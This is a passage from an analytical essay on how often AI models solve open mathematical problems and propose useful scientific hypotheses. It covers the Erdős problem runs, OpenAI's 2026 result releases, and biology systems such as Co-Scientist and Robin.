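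Two later experiments suggest how much help other models need. Understanding AI reports that Xiao Ma, a researcher at the University of Michigan, got GPT-5.5, an already publicly available model, to disprove the conjecture with one small hint. In *Stellar Colosseum* (2026), researchers gave the problem to cooperating agents based on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, without internet access. After 15 rounds of exploration, the agents arrived at the central idea of OpenAI's proof. Both tests came after OpenAI's announcement, so the people running them knew that the conjecture was false and which problem was worth trying.

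OpenAI also measured how often its own models solve the problem with different amounts of computing. According to Understanding AI, its chart shows that the internal model succeeds about half the time with the most computing. At that rate, five independent runs have a 97% chance of producing at least one disproof. That is a high success rate for a problem that stood for 80 years, but OpenAI chose the problem for this test because the model had already solved it. The rate on open problems in general must be much lower.

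We have no comparable rate for people. Hundreds of mathematicians may have tried the problem without success, but most of them were trying to prove something false. The companion paper describes only one attempt to find a counterexample with number fields, Tsimerman's, and it was brief. Comparing the model's 50% with a human rate of zero would be misleading, since the model and the mathematicians were hardly attempting the same thing.

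### What people did with the idea

The experiments on analogy suggest that people who miss a connection can often use it once they get a hint. Something similar happened here. Before the end of May, *The sum-product conjecture is false for real numbers* (Bloom, Sawin and colleagues, 2026) used number fields of growing degree to settle another well-known question that Erdős posed in 1976.

The sum-product problem is about how many different sums and products the members of a finite set of numbers, A, can form. The numbers from 1 to n have fewer than 2n different sums, but almost n² different products. The powers of two from 2 to 2ⁿ have about n²/2 different sums, but fewer than 2n different products. Erdős conjectured that for every set A, the larger of the two counts is close to the square of the size of A.

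An earlier example came close to disproving the conjecture. It multiplies a short geometric progression, such as powers of two, by a run of consecutive whole numbers, which gives it some of the benefit of both. The saving was too small to disprove the conjecture because powers of two are so spread out. Bloom and colleagues replaced both parts with grids from a number field of high degree, which produced much denser sets that still behaved like geometric progressions. For these sets, both counts stay below |A|^(2 − c) for a fixed c above zero, where |A| is the number of members. They estimate that c is at least 0.00000087, which is enough to make the conjecture false for real numbers. The conjecture remains open for whole numbers.

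Bloom and colleagues say the unit distance disproof inspired them to try number fields of growing degree, and that their construction needed far less number theory. They used GPT-5.5 Pro as a sounding board and it suggested one short lemma, but the main ideas were human. Computational Complexity's tongue-in-cheek blog post *Humans Solve Erdos Problem!!* (2026) points out that the necessary ideas already existed but the right combination was hard to find, that algebraic number theory is not a standard tool in this area, and that most people believed the conjecture. These points largely match Bloom's conditions.

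This problem was also misleading in the same way as the first one. Lemley and Chew (2026) proved in *The sum-product conjecture holds for fixed-field lattice product constructions* that the new construction gives no counterexample within any single number field, so testing it one field at a time would have found none.

Mathematicians kept finding uses for these sequences of fields. According to *The Minkowski grid has robustly many repeated distances* (2026), one of its authors used ChatGPT to combine them with a recent counting method, and found sets of n points in which surprisingly small subsets must contain the same distance twice. Another author had already used the fields to find a counterexample to a different problem. But Sawin found serious obstacles to applying the idea to the distinct distances problem that Guth and Katz studied, or to unit distances in three dimensions.

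This burst of results makes it hard to blame the earlier failures on a lack of ability. At least two of the four people who solved the sum-product problem, Bloom and Sawin, had just spent weeks studying the model's proof, and then needed very little help. Before May, they had lacked a reason to think that fields of growing degree were worth the trouble.

### Seldom made, but within reach

The case is good evidence that people seldom make such connections. The unit distance problem was perhaps the best-known problem in its area. Erdős lectured about it repeatedly and eventually offered $500 for a proof or disproof. The theorem behind the new fields had been in print since 1964. If mathematicians could miss this connection for about six decades, they have probably missed others on problems that hardly anyone works on.

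Mathematicians had used these fields on other problems, though. As Alon and colleagues point out, Hendrik Lenstra used the same kind of fields to construct error-correcting codes in a 1986 paper, and Litsyn and Tsfasman used them a year later to pack spheres densely in many dimensions. Those problems involve high-dimensional grids from the start, so fields of high degree were natural to try. The unit distance problem is set in the plane, and nothing in its statement suggests a space of many dimensions, so people missed the connection.

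The same facts show that a valuable connection was within reach for years. The companion paper proves the result in a few pages, and Victor Wang, one of its authors, says that a reader needs only a first or second graduate course in algebraic number theory. Whether that makes it low-hanging fruit depends on what counts as noticing the connection. Tsimerman found that thinking of number fields was not enough. Much less work remained for someone who had also thought of letting the degree grow while keeping the primes fixed.

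Litt does count the disproof as low-hanging fruit. He compares it to two other well-known problems that were solved by fairly short, clever arguments: the finite field Kakeya conjecture and the sensitivity conjecture. He thinks such cases have been relatively rare, but suspects that many more are about to appear. He suggests that people working on these problems may have settled on a wrong belief or a poor approach, or that the solution may need ideas from an area they don't know. If so, he argues, the incentives that push mathematicians to specialise "have cost us some high-quality science".

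Litt's expectation is partly a guess, because a single success doesn't show how many other problems are like this one. He told Scientific American that the model "got lucky" in finding a case where experts had tried and missed something, though he guessed that such cases are not that rare. He also doubts that every field has as many of them. In his own areas, algebraic and arithmetic geometry, he thinks well-known problems usually need new theory, which no search through existing knowledge would supply. But so few people work in those areas that arguably every problem in them lacks attention, so easier connections may have gone unnoticed because nobody had time to look.

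## AI runs through lists of open mathematical problems

Trying every problem on a list and reporting all the outcomes gives a success rate, which a single success like the unit distance proof can't give. Since late 2025, companies, academics and hobbyists have run models through several such lists. Litt has remarked that AI mathematics works by trawling lists.

Bloom's website of Erdős problems has the longest record. He launched it in 2023 with a couple of hundred problems, mainly for his own use, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) reports that the site held 1,105 problems by 31 October 2025, of which 685 were open.

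### Solutions that were already in print

On this site, "open" roughly means only that at least one professional mathematician has searched the internet for a published solution without finding one. Erdős wrote more than 1,500 papers and scattered his questions across them, so mathematicians sometimes spent time on problems that someone had already solved.

In autumn 2025 the mathematician Mehtaab Sawhney looked up one of the problems with ChatGPT, which gave him a reference to a solution. He and Mark Sellke, who had recently joined OpenAI, then used GPT-5 to look for more. They found published solutions to ten problems, about 1.5% of the open list, and partial progress on ten others.

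Old solutions were easy to mistake for new ones. On Christmas morning 2025 Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, posted an AI proof for Problem 333. He believed it was the first Erdős problem that a language model had solved entirely by itself. A few hours later another user pointed out that Erdős had published a solution in 1977. In January GPT-5.2 Pro produced a counterexample for Problem 397, but *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) recounts that the problem was nearly the same as a question from a 2012 test for choosing China's olympiad team.

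Finding a forgotten solution is useful because it stops people from working on a problem that is already solved. It isn't a discovery by connection, because the result is not new. But some cases come close to what Swanson called undiscovered public knowledge. The answer to Problem 1089 was in an offhand remark in a 1981 paper whose authors seem not to have known that Erdős had asked the question. Anyone who had seen both the question and the remark could have matched them, but apparently nobody did for more than forty years.

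AI tools helped reclassify about 100 problems as solved in the months after October 2025, and Scientific American reports that most of this help was a kind of literature search.

### New solutions to Erdős problems

Google DeepMind carried out the first large run with a full account of its failures. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes how the agent Aletheia tried all 700 problems that were still open in early December 2025. Aletheia checked its own answers and accepted 212. Mathematicians then judged 200 of these definitely right or wrong and the other 12 ambiguous.

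| Verdict on the 200 answers | Number |
|---|---|
| Wrong | 137 |
| Correct, but only for a reading that Erdős did not intend | 50 |
| Correct, with a solution that Aletheia found in the literature | 5 |
| Correct, with an argument that someone had already published | 4 |
| Correct and apparently new | 4 |

Four new results from 700 problems is a success rate of about 0.6%, and two of the four settled only part of a problem. The count was once nine, but it fell as the team and outside experts found more of the solutions in older papers. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of the field, still gives it as five. Feng and colleagues think people may also have found the remaining four but not thought them worth publishing.

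They judge that none of the four would make a research paper by itself, and that some were at the level of student exercises. They conclude that these problems had stayed open because they were obscure, and that the right expert could have dealt with nearly all of them easily. This is good evidence that there were easy results left to find, though the ones found here were minor.

Hobbyists were working through the same list. Barreto and his friend Liam Price found that GPT-5.2 made little progress when they told it a problem was unsolved, so they worded their prompts to make problems look easier than they were. In early January 2026 they got a solution to Problem 728 that nobody could find in print, although Feng and colleagues note that it closely follows earlier human arguments. In a database of attempts by Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven, the success rate on Erdős problems was one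 to two percent that month, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem*.

The solutions became more interesting in the spring. Mathematicians had worked for 60 years on Problem 1196, which is about sets of whole numbers in which no member divides another. Physics World reports that Price gave GPT-5.4 Pro only the problem statement and that it found a proof. People who had tried the problem usually began by restating it in terms of probability. The model skipped that step, but Terence Tao told Nature that its proof implicitly links whole numbers with probability. Litt, who was unimpressed by earlier AI solutions, called this one "reasonably interesting".

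In May a second Google DeepMind team ran an agent on 353 statements of Erdős problems written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. The agent resolved nine statements, or 2.5%, for a few hundred dollars per problem. Those nine belonged to seven problems, and *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) counts only four of the seven as unambiguously resolved.

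The same team had more success with conjectures from an online encyclopedia of integer sequences, resolving 44 of about 500. But it had asked Gemini to leave out famous problems and pick good candidates for automated proof. *OEIS Open* (2026), which reuses these conjectures to compare models, finds that nearly half concern sequences whose entries list no references. The higher success rate may only mean that these problems were easier.

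### Bloom's 68 hardest

Bloom has criticised using his whole website as a benchmark, because the problems differ so much in difficulty and in how much people have worked on them. He and Tom Adamczewski of the research group Epoch AI therefore picked the 68 open conjectures that Bloom considered most interesting and difficult. A human solution to any of them would merit a paper in a high-level journal.

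Five models each made one attempt at every conjecture, with a budget of $300 and no internet access, and had to prove or disprove it in Lean. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra resolved two conjectures, or 3%. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5 and two versions of Anthropic's Claude Fable resolved none. These scores may understate mathematical ability, since a model can find a correct argument and use up its budget while translating it into Lean.

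Adamczewski and Bloom then gave GPT-6 Astra more attempts, often with larger budgets. After spending more than $220,000, they had solutions to five of the 68 problems. One was a counterexample to Problem 1, which Erdős posed in 1931.

Among the 61 conjectures with at least two recorded attempts, the model succeeded in 14 of 192 attempts, or about 7%. If every conjecture were equally likely to be solved on each attempt, those 14 successes would probably have covered about a dozen conjectures, but they covered only five. The model solved one conjecture in all six attempts and another in all four, while 172 attempts at 56 others all failed. The low success rate therefore reflects a list where some problems are comfortably within the model's reach and most are out of reach, at least at these budgets, rather than a small chance on every problem.

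### Ten results in August 2026

On 1 August 2026 OpenAI released ten results from an internal version of Astra, on subjects from sphere packing to quantum games. The results resolved three Erdős problems. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* puts the token cost of finding the solutions at roughly $2,000 in total, or about $200 each.

That figure leaves out the failures. OpenAI called the ten "a selection" and did not say how many problems it had tried, as the programmer Willison (2026) pointed out the same day. Noam Brown, a researcher at the company, acknowledged that it had tried other major problems without success. The only number in circulation is a rumour, repeated by the number theorist Frank Calegari in his post *OpenAI, updated* (Persiflage, 2026), that OpenAI tried "something like 500 problems". Calegari considers that number within the expected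 range.

If the rumour is right, the success rate was about 2%. If failed attempts also cost as much as successful ones, each result cost about $10,000, not $200. In Adamczewski and Bloom's main test, attempts cost up to $300 and 3% succeeded, so each success cost up to about $10,000.

The mathematician Levent Alpöge soon gave Claude Fable the same ten problems, with a generic prompt and no internet access. It solved five within 24 hours, according to *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, a post by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. Yet versions of Fable scored zero out of 68 on Bloom's selection. The budgets and the lists both differed. Alpöge's list contained only problems that another model had just solved, so OpenAI had already removed the ones that were too hard.

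### 372 results from about 4,000 problems

OpenAI's release of 6 October 2026 was far larger, and this time the company said how many problems it had attempted, about 4,000, using an unreleased model. OpenAI published 722 manuscripts and sorted them into 372 groups of related results. Almost every one came from a single agent answering a single prompt, as Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) notes. A typical result took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing.

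Dividing 372 by 4,000 gives 9.3%. For several reasons, this is only a rough success rate.

The 372 successes include partial progress. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI claims full solutions for 63% of these problems and solutions to special cases for another 27%. Counting only full solutions leaves about 234, or 5.9% of the 4,000.

The groups may not match the problems one for one. If the 4,000 problems included a conjecture and two of its special cases, one proof could settle all three but appear as a single group, which would make the 9.3% rate too low. The rate would be too high if several groups came from one problem. The successes also aren't independent, because some manuscripts rely on others in the release.

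Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026) notes that OpenAI did not name every problem it attempted, so outsiders can't calculate a separate rate for famous problems, combinatorics or any other category. The results cover 90 of the 500 open problems that AI models ranked as the most important in mathematics. That is 18%, about twice the overall rate. The 90 may include partial results, but obscurity can't explain them the way it explained Aletheia's four.

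Errors have little effect on the rate. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day over a sign error, and 14 others needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level. At release, 300 manuscripts, or about 42%, came with a Lean-checked proof. In November the Xena Project, which promotes Lean, put the share at about 45%. Ten months earlier, mathematicians had rejected more than two-thirds of the answers that Aletheia passed as potentially correct. OpenAI could choose what to publish, so the two figures are not strictly comparable, but the difference is very large.

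Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that three hours of this computing costs between $100 and $1,000. If failures cost the same as successes, the whole run cost between $400,000 and $4 million, or about $1,100 to $11,000 for each of the 372 groups.

The table brings the runs together, leaving out old solutions that models found in the literature.

| List and who ran it | Reported | Tried | New results | Rate |
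|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Erdős problems, Google DeepMind | January 2026 | 700 | 4 | 0.6% |
| Erdős statements in Lean, Google DeepMind | May 2026 | 353 | 9 | 2.5% |
| Integer sequence conjectures, Google DeepMind | May 2026 | About 500 | 44 | About 9% |
| OpenAI's August problems | August 2026 | About 500, by rumour | 10 | About 2% |
| Bloom's selection, GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 68 | 2 | 3% |
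| OpenAI's October problems | October 2026 | About 4,000 | 372 | About 9% |

The rates don't form a trend, because the lists differ in difficulty. The 0.6% is for problems the right expert could have solved quickly, while the 3% is for some of the hardest problems on the same website. Models clearly improved much more between those two runs than the fivefold rise in the rate suggests.

Even the October figure soon went out of date. One of its partial results concerned the Riemann hypothesis, the conjecture that certain zeros of a function connected with the prime numbers all lie on one line. OpenAI's model showed that none lies beyond a certain distance from that line. In November Alpöge and Claude proved the full hypothesis. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how hard some computing problems are, had been refuted in October. The proof and the refutation are single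 results on famous questions, so they don't give a success rate. In *Initial Thoughts on RH* (2026), Calegari is also unsure how much of Alpöge's record comes from skill in directing AI and how much from access to better models and more computing.

### What people had done with the same problems

By October 2025, Bloom's site listed about 420 of its 1,105 problems (38%) as settled. People had settled nearly all of those 420, over the more than ninety years since Problem 1 was posed. Noga Alon estimates that he has solved a few dozen of the listed problems over his career.

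Just before models began contributing, from January 2024 to August 2025, the site changed 111 problems from open to solved, or between five and six a month. Some of these changes only recorded older proofs. From the end of October 2025 to August 2026, the number of settled problems rose from about 420 to 565, or roughly 15 a month. That increase includes new AI proofs, human proofs, old solutions that models found, and problems that were already solved when Bloom added them.

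None of these is a success rate per attempt, because nobody knows how often people tried. Hundreds of mathematicians have thought about some Erdős problems, while other problems may never have had a serious attempt. Tao warns that the problems vary in difficulty by "several orders of magnitude" and that nobody has seriously studied many of the easier ones, according to The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdos problem*. Bloom says that many of the problems AI solved had been forgotten until his website popularised them.

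Bloom's selection of 68 conjectures is the nearest thing to a count of problems with serious effort behind them. Most of the 68 have received a great deal of attention in recent decades, and together they make up about a tenth of the 652 conjectures and questions that were open in August 2026. Bloom adds that three Erdős problems AI had solved by then, including the unit distance problem, were famous and had been studied in numerous papers.

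Some people have described their own failed attempts at problems solved in the OpenAI releases. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, writes in *What I write about the day after the most earth-shattering event* (2026) that he worked hard on several of the October problems in the 1990s and early 2000s. Jake Boggan, whose comment Willison reposted, spent thousands of hours over 24 years on Barnette's conjecture, a problem about paths through networks. Other problems had fewer people working on them. An anonymous researcher whom Mowshowitz quotes joked that AI results look astonishing in other fields, but in one's own field they mean AI has beaten Dan, the only person who seriously tried the problem in the last decade.

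Comparing models with people on a list of open problems is unfair to people, because a problem leaves the list when someone solves it, so the human success rate on the remaining problems is zero. First Proof, a test organised by mathematicians, has the opposite bias, because people had already solved all of its problems. The problems came up in the contributors' own research, and the contributors had found short proofs that they had not published or posted online.

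In the first round, in February 2026, OpenAI ran an internal model on all ten problems. In *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), the company judged that at least five of the model's proofs were probably correct. It also noted that at least a couple of the problems had been open for years before the contributors solved them. In the second round, the organisers ran four AI systems themselves, and thirty expert referees reviewed 39 submissions without knowing who had written them. At least one of the four systems received a passing grade on seven of the ten problems, so the success rate for any single system may be lower than 70%.

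The same model can therefore solve most problems on one list and 3% of those on another, depending on whether the list contains problems that people have already solved or ones they have tried and failed to solve. For a fair comparison, someone would have to give models and experts the same new problems, which neither group had tried before.

### Familiar methods and distant fields

A solution to an open problem may extend a method from the same field or introduce a new idea, so it isn't always a discovery by connection. Adamczewski and Bloom say that solutions often combine existing ideas and techniques, and that experts may need time to tell a significant new idea from repackaged old ones.

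Jared Duker Lichtman of Stanford University said the results in the October release use existing techniques in ingenious ways. Only 78 of the 372 results are counterexamples like the unit distance result.

Experts have described the methods behind a handful of the 2026 results in enough detail to suggest how far apart the ingredients were. The last column is a rough judgement based on those descriptions.

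| Result | Method | Distance between ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Progress on the Riemann hypothesis (October) | A new sieve, and a way to make two existing comparison methods compatible | Same field |
| No algorithm can decide whether every equation has a solution in fractions (October) | New theorems about elliptic curves and related objects, applied to a question about algorithms | Different fields with a long history of contact |
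| A theorem on repeated quantum games (August) | An earlier partial proof, extended with techniques from operator theory and functional analysis | Neighbouring fields |
| Erdős Problem 1, on sets whose subsets all have different sums | Matrices with ever smaller determinants, used to build the sets | Neighbouring fields |
| Erdős Problem 74, on colouring networks | An elementary step-by-step argument | Same field |

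The quantum result is an example of a modest connection. Henry Yuen worked on the problem for a couple of years as a graduate student and proved a weaker version in 2016. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* (2026), he describes this as some of his proudest work. The model started where his paper stopped and got past its limits with techniques that he thinks operator theorists and functional analysts probably know collectively. A month earlier, Yuen had tried GPT-5.5 on the problem, and it made little progress.

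Three of the five results used methods from another field, but none connected fields as distant as those in the unit distance proof. Only two of the five come from October, and Leech and colleagues picked those for their importance, so we can't estimate what share of the 372 connected distant fields. The success rate for discoveries by connection must be lower than the rate for all results, perhaps much lower.

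Lists also make the model's task easier. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026) sampled 50 open problems that papers reported solving with AI, and 14 came from Erdős, which suggests that lists strongly influence which problems models solve. Litt says that in his own research, finding the statements of crucial lemmas is often much harder than proving them. A problem on a list is already stated precisely, and usually someone thinks it is worth solving, so the model only has to find the idea that solves it. The person Patel imagined would have had to find both the problem and the idea that connects to it without being asked.

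## Model hypotheses against expert hypotheses outside mathematics

Patel's question was about cures, and Amodei expected models to show their advantage in biology first. Ideas take longer to test in biology than in mathematics, where a computer can check a proof written in Lean. A proposed treatment has to work in cells, then in animals and finally in patients, so researchers can test only a few of the hypotheses that models produce. Researchers also usually choose the question.

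Machines were making discoveries in biology before ChatGPT. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) describes Adam, a robot that formed hypotheses about yeast genes, chose experiments to distinguish between them, and ran the experiments itself. But Adam reasoned from background knowledge written in formal logic, so its success has little bearing on whether a system that has read most of the literature will notice connections in it.

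### Bacteria and borrowed tails

The best-known test of language models in biology concerns how genes spread between bacteria. Phages, the viruses that infect bacteria, have a head that holds their DNA and a tail that attaches to the bacterium. Some bacteria carry stretches of DNA called cf-PICIs, which can make their own heads but no tails. A given tail usually fits only a few kinds of bacteria, yet cf-PICIs are found in many species. José Penadés and Tiago Costa of Imperial College London found that an infected bacterium bursts and releases tailless cf-PICI heads, which pick up loose tails from different phages. The tail determines which species the DNA can enter.

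Google wanted scientists to try Co-Scientist, a system of Gemini-based agents that propose, criticise and rank hypotheses. Costa first asked it about another form of gene transfer and got five hypotheses, which would have taken months to test. In The Cognitive Revolution's *What did Google's AI Co-Scientist "Discover"?*, the two scientists recall that Penadés then realised they could test the system faster by asking a question they had already answered. They had kept the answer secret while they applied for a patent. According to Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), Co-Scientist returned five ranked explanations within two days, and the top one was that cf-PICIs use tails from different phages.

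One of the two objections that forum users raised in reply to Demski was that someone who already knows the answer will probably recognise something like it among five guesses. The ranking partly answers this objection. With 20 equally plausible explanations, for example, five random guesses would include the right one 25% of the time, but the first guess would be right only 5% of the time.

The other objection was that the team had already published a related finding and supplied it to the system. Horizons' *A new AI can generate correct hypotheses* (2025) reports that Co-Scientist received the research question, the introduction to the unpublished paper and its list of references. Penadés agrees that the facts behind the hypothesis had already been published. Biologists had known for years that the tail determines which bacteria a phage can enter and that infected cells produce spare tails.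 Experiments 50 or 60 years ago showed that mixing loose heads with loose tails produces working phages.

The answer can still count as a discovery by connection even though these findings were already in the literature. The reference list is a bigger problem because it narrowed the system's search, much like the hint in the fortress experiments. But the list was apparently not enough for other AI systems, since Penadés said that none of those he and Costa tried with the same input came up with the answer.

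Co-Scientist's answer was also incomplete. It proposed that the heads interact with different tails, and even suggested studying the two proteins that join head to tail, but it did not work out that the joining happens outside the cell. Penadés described its reply as "crap" when the scientists asked how the idea could work.

His explanation of why his team took so long resembles what mathematicians said about the unit distance problem. He knew the relevant facts but assumed that bursting cells release only complete particles, each with a head and a tail. For years the laboratory had bacteria that produced plenty of packed heads but transferred little or no DNA. Then a student deleted the dormant phages in one strain one at a time and found that removing a particular phage stopped the transfer even though the cf-PICI was still active. One phage was activating the cf-PICI and another was supplying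 the tails.

Penadés's team had already made this discovery, so it can't count as one by the model. It is also unfair to compare the system's two days with the team's years, which included the experiments that proved the answer. The result is still good evidence that a model could find a connection that specialists had overlooked for a long time. But it comes from a single question, which Penadés chose because he knew the answer. He called it "the perfect system to test" because all the pieces were available, and said that both Google and his team had been lucky. Estimating a success rate would require repeating the test with many unpublished results and reporting every failure.

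The experimental study and the comparison with AI both appeared in the journal Cell, according to Imperial College London's *‘Microbial piracy’ uncovers new way to fight drug-resistant infections*. In *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer*, Gottweis, Penades and colleagues (2025) report that some of the system's other top hypotheses led to new research in their laboratories. One suggestion was to check whether cf-PICIs also spread by conjugation, in which bacteria pass DNA directly to each other, and Penadés said his team had begun to test it.

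### Drugs for leukaemia and liver scarring

Google also tested Co-Scientist on questions whose answers were unknown. In *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (2026), researchers had it look for new uses for 2,300 approved drugs across 34 types of cancer, about 78,000 drug-cancer pairs. They then focused on acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. Oncologists read the 30 top-ranked suggestions and picked five to test on cells in the lab.

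Three of the five drugs inhibited leukaemia cells, but there was already some evidence for all three. Doctors had given one, binimetinib, to leukaemia patients in an earlier trial, with limited success. Co-Scientist proposed using it at a different stage of treatment, which is reasonable but doesn't connect two separate literatures.

The researchers next asked for drugs with no earlier evidence against this leukaemia. Experts picked three from the system's list, and one of them, KIRA6, worked. It halved growth at 10 nanomolar in the most sensitive type of leukaemia cell, compared with 180 nanomolar in the non-cancerous control cells. Two of the other three types needed 870 and 1,750 nanomolar. A dose high enough to work against those two would harm the control cells first, so KIRA6 looks promising for some forms of the disease at most. Co-Scientist's output mentioned earlier research on the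 drug's target in this leukaemia and rated the idea as moderately novel.

Neither experiment included drugs that oncologists had picked without the system, or drugs picked at random, so we can't tell whether three out of five, or one out of three, is a good result. Many compounds that kill cancer cells in a dish later fail in patients.

In an experiment on liver fibrosis, the scarring that leads to cirrhosis, the expert Gary Peltz of Stanford University picked two existing drugs after reviewing the literature, and Co-Scientist picked three. According to Google DeepMind, neither of Peltz's drugs helped in tests on live human liver cells, while two of Co-Scientist's blocked the scarring and helped liver cells regenerate.

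This is the most direct comparison between a model and an expert in the Co-Scientist tests, but it covers only five drugs. If we divided them at random into groups of three and two, both successful drugs would land in the group of three 30% of the time. The comparison also involved only one expert, and another might have chosen better.

People had also narrowed the search in advance. They asked Co-Scientist about epigenetic changes, which affect whether genes are active without altering the DNA sequence, and experts selected three of its top hypotheses. One of the successful drugs was vorinostat, a cancer drug that blocks the same family of enzymes as valproic acid. The Co-Scientist paper presents this as an unexpected connection between cancer and liver disease, but vorinostat is one of the best-known drugs that act on epigenetic enzymes, so it is less surprising once someone has asked for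 such drugs.

Google DeepMind's *Co-Scientist* (2026) announced that Google would open the system to individual researchers, after developing it with scientists from more than 100 institutions. *Google DeepMind’s Co-Scientist Graduates from Research Demo to Nature Paper* (2026), from the trade site LabCritics, reports that the biotechnology company Calico confirmed a new hypothesis about how cells respond to stress. If the details hold up, the Calico result would be stronger evidence than the cf-PICI case, because nobody had the answer beforehand.

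### Robin's candidate for macular degeneration

Robin is a system from the research organisation FutureHouse that searches the literature, proposes experiments and analyses the data, while people do the laboratory work. In *Robin*, Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked it for treatments for dry age-related macular degeneration, a major cause of blindness. Robin reviewed 151 papers and proposed ten mechanisms that might cause the disease. Its top-ranked mechanism was the loss of phagocytosis, the process by which cells behind the retina take up and clear debris. After reading about 400 more papers, it proposed 30 drugs that might restore this process.

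The researchers tested the top five. One, Y-27632, increased phagocytosis by blocking an enzyme called ROCK. Robin used the results to propose more drugs, and the researchers tested ten. The best was ripasudil, another ROCK inhibitor, which doctors in Japan already use to treat glaucoma.

The reasoning follows Swanson's three-term pattern. Ripasudil blocks ROCK, blocking ROCK increases phagocytosis, and more phagocytosis might slow dry macular degeneration. Ghareeb and colleagues say nobody had proposed ripasudil for this disease before, but closely related work already existed. Robin had found a paper showing that the ROCK inhibitor Y-27632 improves phagocytosis in retinal cells from human donors, and other researchers had suggested ROCK inhibitors for the wet form of the disease.

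The size of the effect is uncertain. Robin's analysis found that ripasudil increased phagocytosis 7.5-fold, whereas a human analysis put the increase at 1.75-fold. Ghareeb and colleagues point out that analysts of such data must choose which cells to count, and that these choices can change the conclusions. The researchers also measured how well cells took up fluorescent beads instead of the retinal debris Robin had suggested, because the beads were available. Even a large increase wouldn't show that the drug preserves sight.

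Ghareeb and colleagues argue that people have often been slow to see such links. For example, researchers understood by 2010 how the cancer drug dabrafenib works, but took another ten years to discover that it can protect against hearing loss. They found this by screening many drugs in the laboratory, although the effect follows from the drug's known action. The example supports the claim that people miss useful connections, but because it is a success, it can't show how many equally plausible links would have failed.

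In May 2026 Nature published the Robin study alongside Google's. According to Nature Asia (2026), both teams say their proposed treatments still need preclinical and clinical testing. The table shows how far each case had got.

| Question | Who chose it | Hypotheses proposed | Tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How cf-PICIs spread | Scientists who knew the answer | 5 | 1, before the model proposed it | Correct |
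| Leukaemia, drugs with earlier evidence | Google and oncologists | 30 shown to experts | 5 | 3 inhibited leukaemia cells |
| Leukaemia, new candidates | Google and oncologists | A ranked list | 3 | 1 inhibited leukaemia cells |
| Liver fibrosis | Google and Peltz | 3 chosen by experts from the top ranks | 3 | 2 reduced scarring in liver tissue grown in the laboratory |
| Dry macular degeneration | FutureHouse | 30 in the first round | 15 over two rounds | At least 2 increased phagocytosis |

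### Kosmos and its audited statements

Kosmos, from FutureHouse's spin-off Edison Scientific, works with more data and less supervision. A scientist supplies a dataset and a broad goal, and the system spends up to 12 hours analysing the data and reading papers before writing a report. In *Kosmos* (2025), Mitchener and colleagues asked independent scientists to check 102 statements from the system's reports, and the scientists judged 81 of them (79.4%) accurate.

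Accuracy was 85.5% for the 55 statements about data analysis and 82.1% for the 28 about the literature, but 57.9% for the 19 that interpreted or combined findings. A discovery made by connecting findings depends on this last kind of statement. If a conclusion needed two such statements and their errors were independent, both would be right about a third of the time.

Mitchener and colleagues also describe seven discoveries by Kosmos. Three reproduced existing findings that it had not looked up, and four were new. They chose these seven as highlights, so we can't calculate a success rate from them. The audit is more informative because it shows how much a scientist would need to check before acting on a report.

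### Rated novelty and finished research

Since experiments are slow, many studies instead ask experts to rate written ideas without telling them whether a person or a model produced each one. *A Survey on Hypothesis Generation for Scientific Discovery* (Alkan, Sourav and colleagues, 2025) finds that reviewers in many such studies judge model ideas at least as novel as human ones, but that reviewers often disagree with each other.

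The best-known study of this kind is *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), by Si, Yang and Hashimoto. They paid 49 researchers in language technology to write ideas on set topics, and used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to generate ideas on the same topics. In blind reviews by 79 researchers, the model's ideas averaged 5.64 out of 10 for novelty, and the human ideas averaged 4.84. The reviewers thought the model's ideas might be slightly less feasible.

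Si, Hashimoto and Yang then tested how good the ideas were in practice. In *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), 43 researchers each carried out a randomly assigned idea, spending over 100 hours on average, and wrote a short paper about it. Other researchers reviewed the papers blind. Scores for the model's ideas fell much more than those for the human ideas, including on novelty and effectiveness, and the model's ideas lost their earlier lead.

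One reason is that reviewers can't tell from a proposal whether a method works. An unusual combination looks novel even if it makes no sense to someone who tries to build it. Reviewers of the finished papers could see how the method performed and whether the experiments were rigorous.

The way the researchers selected the model's ideas may also have contributed. They generated 4,000 ideas per topic, of which only about 200 were distinct, and had a model rank them. Picking the highest-ranked of many ideas favours those that look better than they are, so we should expect their scores to fall once someone tries them. Each human author contributed one idea, which leaves less room for this effect.

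These results come from a 2024 model, and today's models may choose better. But the tension between reliability and originality that Smalheiser and colleagues saw in literature-based discovery remains, and Google DeepMind describes it too.

### Matching ideas with later papers

In *DiscoveryRSI*, Zhong, Wu and colleagues (October 2026) had agents propose and revise hypotheses, mostly about medicine, then trained a model on the steps that had contributed to the best ones. After two rounds, an automated grader's average score for quality had risen from 4.86 to 5.39 out of 10. The hypotheses became easier to test and took more account of alternative explanations, but their scores fell from 4.87 to 4.58 for novelty and from 6.48 to 6.04 for importance.

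Twenty-seven doctors, medical students and doctoral students reviewed 292 proposals without knowing which model had written them. On a scale from 1 to 4, DiscoveryRSI and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna both averaged 2.31 for how far their proposals went beyond known work. The reviewers did not rate any ideas written by people, so this comparison can't replace the one by Si and colleagues.

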